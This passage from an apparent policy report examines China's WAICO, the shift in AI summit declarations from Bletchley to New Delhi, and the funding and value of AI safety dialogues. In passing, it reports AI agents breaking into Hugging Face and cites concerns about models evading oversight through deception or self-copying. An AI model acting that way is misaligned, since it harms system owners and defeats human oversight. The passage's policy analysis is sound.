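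The conference also gives safety researchers some space. Concordia AI ran a forum there on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it was the conference's official adviser on governance, according to China Focus. The scientists' dialogue in Shanghai took place the same week as the 2025 conference. But the 2026 conference had more than 140 forums, and some of those on "governance" covered topics other than preventing disasters. At one of them, Fudan University presented an index that rates AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The university also announced a programme for visiting scholars from those countries, as CGTN's *World AI Conference* reports.

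### From principles to a treaty

China has made several proposals for governing AI internationally, most of them at the conference. Xi announced the first at a Beijing forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

| Date | Text | Who would do what | Part that concerns safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Governments would test AI according to its risks and give developing countries more say; developers would make systems easier to explain and predict | Several principles, including that AI must always stay under human control |
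| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Governments would cooperate on research, strengthen regulation and support the UN's role | One of five parts, with an emphasis on data security and privacy |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Governments, companies and international bodies would build infrastructure, share data, train people and agree on standards | One of 13 points, on assessing risks, testing systems and sharing information about threats |
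| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | Member governments would cooperate through a new body in Shanghai | One of three aims |
| July 2026 | AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan | Countries would cooperate in eight areas, including computing power and open ecosystems | One of the eight areas, "security governance" |

Counting headings is crude, because a technical standard can also be a safety measure. Still, every text addresses safety, and only the first gives it much prominence. The texts from 2023 to 2025 also set no deadlines, so a tracker like the one for the Seoul pledges would have nothing to count.

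The bigger change in the proposals was in who would do the work. In 2023 China supported talks within the United Nations about an international institution for AI. In 2025 Li proposed a separate organisation based in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), though as a guest at the conference he could hardly have criticised it. The new body is independent of the UN, but its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

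The 2026 conference seems to have served as a deadline. Until 16 July no country had formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters story in HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. That day, on the eve of the conference, 29 countries signed. Their governments must have settled the text earlier, so the conference explains when they signed better than why they joined. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, after the conference. Most sent only an ambassador or another diplomat, so a country evidently didn't need a big occasion to sign.

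### The organisation so far

By November the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, had 38 signers. The first 29, listed in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Ten of the 29 are African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed later in July, although some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought that few African countries had taken part. No member of the G7 or the European Union had signed, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, so the participants were right that no Western power had joined.

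Signing is only the first step towards joining a treaty. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, in early November, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it. Klerk.ru may have confused the two dates, so it isn't certain that the treaty is in force.

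The organisation has nevertheless held a first meeting, in Beijing. It has no published budget or staff numbers, and in November the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting it up and running. It also isn't clear what members must pay, report or do. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that membership comes without conditions about a country's political system or values. That makes joining easy, so 38 signatures are weak evidence that the signers will change anything, for the reason Downs and his co-authors gave about shallow treaties.

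The RCC, a body for communications agencies in former Soviet states, gives the clearest account of the organisation's tasks in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It lists the aims as expanding international cooperation, increasing access to AI, and promoting AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. The main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source software. None of these functions is specifically about safety. The organisation could use the first to write safety standards, or equally to write standards that help Chinese companies sell their products.

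### Who is it for?

Chinese leaders present WAICO as help for countries that have little say in other forums. Xi said it answered "the call of the Global South", and Guterres told the same audience that every nation needs a seat at the table. Governments showed real demand for this in the consultations before the UN dialogue, and far fewer countries signed on at the Bletchley and Seoul summits than belong to the UN. At the Beijing meeting, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". Iran is under American sanctions, so it has more to gain from such access than most countries.

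But WAICO has so far offered these countries little they couldn't get elsewhere. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises. Anyone can download those models, whether or not their government has signed. The participants also noticed that Chinese companies were becoming less open for commercial reasons and releasing some models in stages. If that continues, a promise of access for WAICO members would become more valuable, but nobody has announced one.

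Others think China is trying to lead an alternative order. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the 2025 proposal as a challenge to American influence over the rules for AI, and quoted Li's warning of a "monopoly". Tanner and colleagues also think that China wants to build alternative institutions. The Business Times' commentary argues that the organisation could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority, and criticises Westerners who dismiss it as a show. Such influence is plausible for standards, since a country that builds its public services on one set of technical rules will find it expensive to switch.

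China's conduct only partly fits this reading. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said China would welcome the United States as a member. Inviting its main rival suggests that China doesn't want a closed bloc, but the invitation carried no risk if China expected a refusal. A rival that accepted would also be joining a body with its headquarters in Shanghai and China as the keeper of its treaty.

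A country can help poorer countries and gain influence over them at the same time, as the United States has often done. Neither has much to do with whether a powerful AI system goes out of control.

The conference itself may give Chinese safety researchers a standing at home that they would otherwise lack. It is hard to dismiss a researcher as repeating foreign worries when they chair a forum at an event that the foreign ministry organises and Xi opens. China Focus comes closest to this view, arguing that Chinese governance institutions influence policy more directly than Western ones because they are closer to the state. Concordia's advisory role shows at least that the organisers wanted its help. But they may have wanted it because officials were already worried about safety, in which case the forum would reflect standing that the researchers already had.

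In May 2026, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed ways for China and the United States to cooperate, and insisted that global AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club, according to aisafetychina. She also warned that governments should not use AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI or open-source models. People who share her views can support both a safety forum and WAICO, but they would probably resist a strict rule on releasing powerful open models, which many safety researchers outside China would want to discuss.

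The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues summarised disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously. Some thought it would take evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change minds in Beijing. The summary does not mention anyone who credited the Shanghai conference with this.

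### An American comparison

The United States has its own series of AI meetings, with a different purpose. Its State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of computer chips, AI and rare earths, the metals needed for many electronic parts. Members sign a non-binding declaration. By the end of the second summit, in June 2026, 24 parties had signed, including the EU and Germany, and Taiwan had endorsed the principles separately.

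Pax Silica has a weaker legal form than WAICO, but it has been quicker to offer money. On 1 July 2026 the State Department invited applications for three projects worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The first will test a system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips and minerals with Panama's ports and customs. The money came from an existing American fund for technology security, so the government might have spent it on something similar anyway. But the call for applications specifies a task, a partner and a budget, and WAICO has published nothing comparable. Several participants in the July discussion still wondered what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public roadmap.

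Neither project is mainly about making AI safe. They are rivals in some respects, but a country can belong to both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Kazakhstan presumably hopes to gain from both powers, and neither seems to have made it choose.

### Has anyone acted differently?

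The Shanghai Declaration and the action plans are at step 1 on the four-step scale, because all that is publicly known is that the conference issued them. WAICO is at step 2, because China and Russia have accepted its agreement under their own laws, and China will reach step 3 when it pays for a headquarters and staff. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, treats ratification in less than four months as proof of China's commitment. Ratifying that quickly is good evidence that China wants the organisation to exist, but almost no evidence about safety, since a government that wanted only influence would have ratified just as quickly.

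The conference may have had a more useful effect on Chinese companies and laboratories. In July 2025, the month of that year's conference, the Chinese companies' alliance updated its safety commitments, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their framework for severe risks. If they were working towards the conference, it affected when they published, just as the Paris deadline affected when the Seoul signers published. Dated drafts would show whether the conference also affected the content of these documents.

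Chinese companies have already begun to stage their releases for commercial reasons. If one of them holds back an open model in 2027 after WAICO publishes a safety test, the delay would count as step 4 only if the company's records or the regulator's orders connected it to the test.

Smaller changes would be easier to check. WAICO could publish a budget with a line for safety, or its members could agree to tell each other about serious AI incidents. A member's regulator could require a test that WAICO designed. Iran has already proposed a department for AI ethics within WAICO, which outsiders will be able to verify, and says that some members liked the idea. Its concerns include the military use of AI, which Chinese and Western safety researchers often leave to others. If the department opens with staff and a programme of work, WAICO will have people whose job is to pursue at least one part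 of its third aim.

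## Can convening do harm?

China's proposals for governing AI gave safety less prominence after 2023, and so did the declarations from the international summits. Critics argue that meetings can even leave the world less safe than if nobody had met, for example by giving governments an excuse not to legislate.

### How the declarations changed

The table compares the four declarations on the same points. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which is more specific than the leaders' text.

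| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Models that evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying themselves | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
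| Thresholds | None | Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before Paris | None | None |
| Duties of developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | A "particular responsibility" for safety | Notes the voluntary pledges from earlier summits | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |

The language on safety was most specific in Seoul, not at Bletchley. The ministers in Seoul also agreed to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries, according to the text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Nine months later, the Paris signers still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", as quoted in Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). But they listed this alongside openness, inclusion and ethics, and didn't describe any catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

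One idea from Bletchley reappeared in New Delhi in a weaker form. The Bletchley signers called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks. In New Delhi, governments agreed that it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", according to the version published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade.

The hosts' priorities probably mattered more than the number of countries, which grew from 28 at Bletchley to 87 in New Delhi. Larger groups often agree on less, but China, India and Saudi Arabia all accepted the Bletchley text, so even a varied group can agree to mention catastrophe. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. At least one hazard became real five months later, when AI agents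 broke into Hugging Face.

Work on severe risks continued despite the weaker wording. Britain's institute kept testing models, and the EU's code of practice, which covers loss of control, came out five months after the Paris summit.

### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

The two governments gave very different reasons. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. It also mentions widespread speculation that the Americans disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion. The German broadcaster DW reports that Vance warned governments against cheap technology that would chain them to an "authoritarian master". He left before Emmanuel Macron argued in the closing speech that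 AI still needed regulation.

Britain complained that the statement was too weak and wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance and a better answer to "harder questions" about national security. A Downing Street spokesman said, "This isn't about the US" (*AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’*, The Independent, 2025). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross, gave almost the same explanation in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

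The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, who found it hard to see what Britain disagreed with. Britain's explanation became less convincing in 2026, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more detail on global governance and very little on security. The United States endorsed it too. Two summits can't prove that Britain was following the United States, but they fit that explanation better than the official one.

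The Paris summit drew criticism. According to RUSI, safety specialists had gone there expecting the organisers to respect the work begun at Bletchley even if priorities shifted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the fact-checking charity Full Fact instead blamed the British government. Among the signers, the Australian government described the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul, and welcomed its inclusive approach, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*.

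### Do pledges delay laws?

Voluntary pledges could delay binding rules. Ministers facing calls for a law can point to the pledges, and companies can argue that a law would only duplicate what they already do.

Britain still has no law on frontier AI, so it is a good case for testing whether summits can delay legislation. If the Bletchley summit caused the delay, the government's reluctance to legislate should have appeared or grown after Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. But his government had already called rules for the models behind chatbots "premature" in a white paper that March. Ritchie and colleagues trace Britain's preference for light regulation back to at least 2016.

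In a 2018 report, a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London and judged existing regulation sufficient. Hosting meetings and avoiding new laws were therefore parts of the same policy five years before the Bletchley summit. A medium-sized country that wants influence over AI but fears driving companies away has reasons to do both.

Political support for a law grew in the eight months after the summit. Sunak had said just before it that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", but in February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding such rules, and Labour promised them in its 2024 election manifesto. If the declaration had reduced the pressure to regulate, support for a law should have fallen.

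Labour then won the election and didn't introduce the bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the party feared losing investment, especially from the United States. Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said some technology companies outspent the British state on innovation and that he had to approach them with "statecraft" and "humility". Britain's market is also small enough that a company might leave rather than comply. These reasons would have existed without any summit.

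The critics' best evidence is a remark by the prime minister, Keir Starmer, who wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". The institute that does the testing became permanent at the Bletchley summit, so the summit helped give him an alternative to a law. But a prime minister worried about investment could have found another reason to delay regulation.

The EU and South Korea also signed the Seoul declaration and now have binding rules, so signing evidently doesn't prevent a government from legislating. The British summits probably didn't cause the delay, though they may have made it more comfortable for ministers. Pledges can also make a law easier to write, and Ritchie and colleagues want Britain to base its frontier law partly on the Seoul commitments.

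### Do declarations reassure people falsely?

A signed statement might lead the public to think a problem has been dealt with, which would weaken the pressure to solve it. Governments do present declarations as achievements. In a press release, the UK government credited the Bletchley Declaration with "establishing shared agreement and responsibility" on the risks, although the signers had not agreed to limit any model.

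There is little sign that the public felt reassured. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their July 2026 discussion saw negative attitudes to AI across Western countries, with job losses the main worry. Declarations can't reassure voters who have never heard of them. Legislators and their staff are more likely to have heard of them, and a busy legislator might well conclude that AI safety is being dealt with.

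Researchers could test this by showing half of a group of legislators' aides a news report about a summit pledge, then asking the whole group whether they would support a binding law. If the aides who read the report were less supportive, that would be good evidence of false reassurance and would also help settle the argument about delay.

### Who sets the agenda?

The hosts' influence is easy to see in the summit series. A host chooses a summit's name, invites the guests and usually writes the first draft of the text. France put sustainability and inclusion in the title of its statement, and India organised its declaration around seven themes, only one of them about secure and trusted AI.

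Companies' influence is harder to establish. At the G7 summit in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce discussed regulation with national leaders over a working lunch. The following month, a new United Nations-backed commission on AI met for the first time. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people without internet access. Helping them is a worthy cause, and they are also a large potential market.

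But companies were involved from the start, and at first they drew attention to catastrophic risks. When the heads of three leading developers met Sunak in May 2023, they told him that Britain could lead a summit. That month they also signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics distrusted this emphasis too. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they feared that special rules for frontier models would concentrate power and distract governments with speculative dangers.

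Critics have accused the meetings of focusing too much on catastrophic risk, and also of focusing too little on it. Both complaints could be right at different times. Governments can't learn much about unreleased models without talking to the people who build them, and attending a summit lunch doesn't show that an executive changed a text. The drafts of the New Delhi declaration would be better evidence of industry influence if they showed who proposed the phrase about industry-led measures.

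The wider agenda also has defenders with no product to sell. Many governments want help building their own AI capacity, and a summit that ignored this would mostly serve the few countries that already have advanced AI. But a summit without that help on its agenda might still do more to prevent a catastrophe, which would affect the other countries too.

### The three warnings from 2023

Guest and colleagues wrote their 2023 guide for organisers of unofficial dialogues, so they didn't discuss company pledges or crowded diplomatic calendars. They warned of too much interest in AI's power, damage to the influence of people who care about safety, and the spread of technical knowledge. Only the first has clearly happened in some form, and meetings may not have caused it.

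An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is also an argument that AI will be very powerful. Guest and colleagues had repeatedly seen people respond to such warnings by wanting their own group to build AI faster. They advised organisers to focus discussions on accidents, which threaten everyone, and to spend little time on military uses, because discussing those encourages people to think about winning.

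The summits did shift their focus from AI's dangers towards its opportunities. Fortune's headline paired the New Delhi declaration with a "$200 billion boost" for India. Guest and colleagues feared this outcome, but it may not have happened for the reason they gave. Investors and ministers had seen what AI could do when ChatGPT came out, a year before the Bletchley summit, and would have wanted a share of it anyway.

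The second warning was that people who meet a rival's experts may lose standing at home. Some observers saw the Pugwash scientists as disloyal, and officials can resent private citizens who appear to be making foreign policy. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that American policymakers sometimes complain that they have to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. In Britain, some Conservatives opposed inviting China to Bletchley. Sunak invited it anyway, because his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less.

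These examples show suspicion, but they don't show that anyone lost influence by attending an AI dialogue. Such losses would be hard to detect, since a researcher who fears for their career can decline the invitation. The phrase "AI safety" did lose standing in Washington. Kara Frederick, who later became an assistant to Donald Trump, said it was "radioactive" in some very conservative circles. But she was describing a quarrel within American politics, which would have happened even without meetings with Chinese scientists.

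Organisers can reduce this risk by inviting people from other countries, so that a dialogue looks less like a private deal between two rivals. Guest and colleagues also suggest choosing participants who disagree about how far to trust the other side. A dialogue is harder to dismiss as naive if it includes known hawks.

The third warning is about sharing knowledge that makes AI both safer and more powerful. For example, developers commonly train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model easier to steer, but also more useful, including to an army. Guest and Williams add that participants might reveal how advanced their country's systems are. It isn't clear whether that would make a race more dangerous. One mathematical model implies that it would, but a later one implies this only if a small lead greatly improves a side's chance of winning.

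Guest and colleagues think that dialogues add little to the spread of knowledge. Researchers can publish the ideas they want to share and keep the rest secret, even at a dialogue. Foreign rivals can also download open models, which is easier than waiting for someone to reveal something by accident. There is no public evidence of a serious leak from an AI safety dialogue, although the people involved would have good reason to hide one. Guest and Williams recommend safer subjects, such as how companies organise outside audits.

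### Too many meetings

Officials have only so much time, and AI meetings now compete for it. In the summer of 2026 Tanner and colleagues covered seven gatherings between 15 June and 25 July:

- the G7 summit in Évian;
- the American supply-chain summit in Washington;
- the UN dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society, all in Geneva;
- the World AI Conference and a series of Asia-Pacific digital meetings, both in China.

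A delegation that attended all seven meetings would have spent 17 of those 41 days in them, not counting travel, and would have had to split up on 7 July, when all three Geneva events were running. Few governments were eligible for every meeting, but a small ministry with one or two AI specialists would have struggled to cover even Geneva. The burden therefore falls hardest on the poorer countries that the wider forums are supposed to include.

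Some of the work also goes unused. An update to the system companies use to report how they manage AI risks came out alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in May. The G7 leaders met a month later and didn't mention it in any of their texts.

Overlap between forums has some advantages. The participants in the July discussion thought the forums were converging on the same risks, partly because their members had read the same scientific reports. If a major power loses interest in one forum, work can continue in another. One speaker thought the UN could be most useful by coordinating existing efforts instead of starting new ones.

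Taking up officials' time with summits does harm only if they would otherwise have done something more useful. Preparing for Bletchley didn't delay a British law on frontier AI, because Sunak's government didn't want one and civil servants had no bill to put aside.

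## What do funders get for the money, and what else could it buy?

Summits and dialogues cost money that could pay for other safety work. To justify a meeting, a funder needs to show that the meeting did more good than the next-best grant would have.

### Who pays for the dialogues?

Three funders have listed grants worth about $2.1 million to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. More than half came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 and describes them only as support for the Forum's "work on AI policy". Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 in 2024, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists as general support. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The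 2026 grant is to help leading scientists work together on reducing AI risks.

These sums don't show what one dialogue costs, because the Safe AI Forum also does research, runs workshops and advises other non-profits. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says that FAR.AI sponsored the Forum from 2023, so some early money for the dialogues may instead appear in grants to FAR.AI. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* says that Founders Pledge and its members have also funded the dialogues, but gives no amount.

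Grants for talks between American and Chinese experts are smaller. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue on AI, $100,000 for one run by Carnegie China and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, listed a $50,000 grant in 2024 for US–China talks run by the Pacific Forum. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give a total of $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States.

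It is harder to work out how much the Future of Life Institute spends on dialogues and summits. The institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, but that total also covers research, grants and public education. The Future of Life Institute (2024) says it gave the organisers of earlier AI summits information and recommendations, and that it hosts monthly AI safety breakfasts in Paris, but the total does not list the cost of either activity separately.

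### What did Bletchley cost?

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. That covers only the department's own costs, but it is several times the six million francs planned for the main event in Geneva. It would fund the British AI institute for about five months at its current budget.

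At the Seoul summit, six months after Bletchley, the British government offered researchers up to £8.5 million to study AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The Bletchley summit had cost more than three times as much. But Sunak also used Bletchley to launch the institute that ran the grants, so the research might have received less money without that summit.

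A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the summit was held when it was because AI was at an "inflection point" and companies would release new models in 2024. That is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that a summit was a better use of £27.7 million than more testing or research.

### Why do funders think it is worth it?

One argument is that even a tiny chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth a lot. *Call Me Maybe*, a study of crisis hotlines posted by Founders Pledge, argues that a hotline that could limit or end a war fought with weapons of mass destruction has high expected value even if it will very probably fail, because such a war could kill so many people. But the study doesn't recommend paying for new hotlines, since the most important pairs of rivals already have them. The value of funding a dialogue likewise depends on how much another meeting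 adds to those already taking place.

Founders Pledge suggests that meetings between experts might have corrected a Soviet mistake about American biological weapons. After the United States renounced these weapons, Soviet officials suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, wrote that he had taken continued defensive work at an American army laboratory as evidence of a secret offensive programme. But he also wrote that the Soviets had "no doubt" about the American programme even if their spies couldn't find concrete evidence of it, so they might not have believed visiting scientists either.

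Funders also want people to know each other before a crisis. Founders Pledge argues, on its page about the National Academies' Conclave, a new series of unofficial talks, that great powers need a channel that works even when their governments have stopped talking for political reasons. Such relationships can't be built in the week they are needed, which is a reason to keep paying for a dialogue in years when it produces nothing. But this also makes a useless dialogue hard to recognise.

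The evidence that meetings create trust is modest. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 analysis that combined many studies of contact between social groups and found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Contact therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in prejudice in those studies (the square of the correlation). Founders Pledge doesn't rely on this research, partly because a change in a few participants' attitudes may not affect what their countries do.

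The case for it depends more on information that is hard to get elsewhere. Even if the other side is lying, participants can learn who attends, who defers to whom and which subjects make the other side uncomfortable. An official who took part in the talks on AI and biology assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to gather intelligence on the official's side, and didn't mind, because "we actually want to impart information".

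The Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue, which received $200,000 with Founders Pledge's advice, gave participants access to Chinese delegates. Reuters reported that the delegates said China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge warns against taking this at face value, but few other grants of that size could have produced the statement.

Funders also support dialogues because doing so is easy. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* said that unofficial diplomacy appeals to philanthropists because it is more direct than research and they can readily pay for it. They can't readily buy a treaty, so dialogues are one of the few options open to them, but that doesn't show that dialogues are effective.

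### Are the good hotels worth paying for?

Founders Pledge defends spending on comfort because senior people may refuse to attend a dialogue without business-class flights and good hotels. Almost every organiser and participant it interviewed stressed the importance of meeting in person, and several thought evening drinks helped people speak frankly. An expensive dialogue could therefore be better value than a cheap one if it attracts people with more influence.

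That is plausible, but the people interviewed also enjoy the hotels, which may bias their answers. Organisers could test part of the claim by recording who declines an invitation and why. Some meetings cost far less. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $20,000 for an Australian AI safety forum, but a national forum doesn't need to bring senior scientists from Beijing, so the costs aren't directly comparable.

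### Whose money can a dialogue accept?

A dialogue can lose influence because of who pays for it. According to Guest and colleagues, Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Others thought Pugwash too anti-communist, and groups on both sides avoided its ideas as a result.

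Chinese institutions may not let their staff attend a dialogue that seems to favour the United States. If it seems to favour China, American officials may ignore its advice. Guest and colleagues recommend funding from foundations with no strong link to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish policy towards the countries taking part.

The Safe AI Forum only partly meets this standard. It refuses company money, which removes one obvious conflict of interest, but two of its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation, are American. A suspicious Chinese official could see the series as an American project even though the American government doesn't fund it.

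Tallinn's money could cause a different problem in Washington. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommended up to $1,607,000 of it for MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. An opponent of such a halt might distrust a dialogue funded by the same donor. More funders with different views would help, since no single funder could then seem to control the dialogue.

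Refusing company money also makes competition for grants tougher. Evaluation researchers can apply to a fund of more than $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Packard Foundation supports both that fund and the dialogues.

### What else would $500,000 buy?

In the same year as his grant to the dialogues, Tallinn gave the same amount to Saturn Data for prototypes of hardware that could enforce limits on how people use AI chips. Such hardware might one day let governments check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

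| Kind of work | What the money was for | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | General support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety | $500,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 |
| Verification | Saturn Data's chip hardware | $500,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 |
| Technical research | FAR.AI's alignment projects | $645,750 | Open Philanthropy |
| Training researchers | The MATS programme, winter 2023–24 | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
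| Evaluation | A Yale study of how persuasive AI models are | $596,200 | Open Philanthropy |
| Evaluation | General support for METR | Up to $548,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 |
| Domestic policy | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | Up to $565,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 |
| EU policy | Six civil society groups working on the AI Act | $733,000 | Longview Philanthropy, 2024 |

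A $500,000 grant would employ about two and a half technical researchers for a year at the British institute's top salary of £145,000, before overheads. They would produce papers or tests that other people could inspect. A funder could more easily see what the grant bought, but not necessarily whether it made AI safer, because a company can ignore a test as easily as a consensus statement.

Verification research and dialogues may also depend on each other. Governments are unlikely to accept strict limits they can't check, and even a perfect checking device is useless if neither side wants an agreement. The scientists in Venice themselves asked for more money for verification. If officials are already willing to talk but have no way to catch cheating, the next $500,000 should probably go to verification hardware.

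Some grants pay directly for things the scientists can only request. Their London statement called for mandatory screening of DNA orders. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which provides screening software. The software can catch dangerous orders before a law is passed, but it can't replace a law, which would also cover suppliers that choose not to screen.

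Domestic policy work can have a clearer route to binding rules. Over half of the Longview Philanthropy fund's 2024 grants went to civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the EU's code of practice. These groups had a specific text to work on and a deadline. A funder could compare their proposals with the final code, but would still have to judge whether the drafters would have written the same clauses without them.

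Funders don't always compare these options side by side. In its main grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks evaluators to estimate how much good each additional sum would do for each applicant. Tallinn's grant to the dialogues came from a separate committee, which acts on its own ideas instead of responding to applications. The fund says a few anonymous voters can approve or reject each of the committee's grants. They may have considered other uses for the $500,000, but the public list doesn't include them.

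Dialogues also compete with other AI governance work for Open Philanthropy's money. Its call for projects, which had a January 2026 deadline, listed international coordination alongside law, policy and technical governance.

### The scientists' time

The grant amounts don't include the attendees' time, which may be the scarcest resource. Bengio, Yao and Hinton all attended the Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. They could have spent those days doing research, advising a government or training younger scientists.

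Suppose 20 senior scientists each spend five days on every meeting in a series of five, counting travel and preparation. That comes to 500 days, or more than two working years. At $4,000 a day, their time is worth $2 million. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the time spent on a series can be worth nearly as much as the cash.

Bengio's time is especially hard to replace. By 2026 he already had leading roles in the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the Singapore Consensus. Little is lost if one more meeting takes the place of a similar one, but much more is lost if it takes the place of his work on safer AI systems.

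### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Organisers spend $3 million on the five meetings, and the scientists' time adds $2 million, for a total of $5 million. Organisers hope the series will bring a US–China safety agreement forward by one year.

Suppose that without the agreement there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an AI disaster costing $10 trillion, and that the agreement would cut this chance by a tenth. Having it a year earlier is then worth

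$10 trillion × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = $1 billion.

The remaining input is the probability that the dialogues bring the agreement forward.

| Probability | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $45 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 0.5% | $5 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | $1 million | −$4 million |

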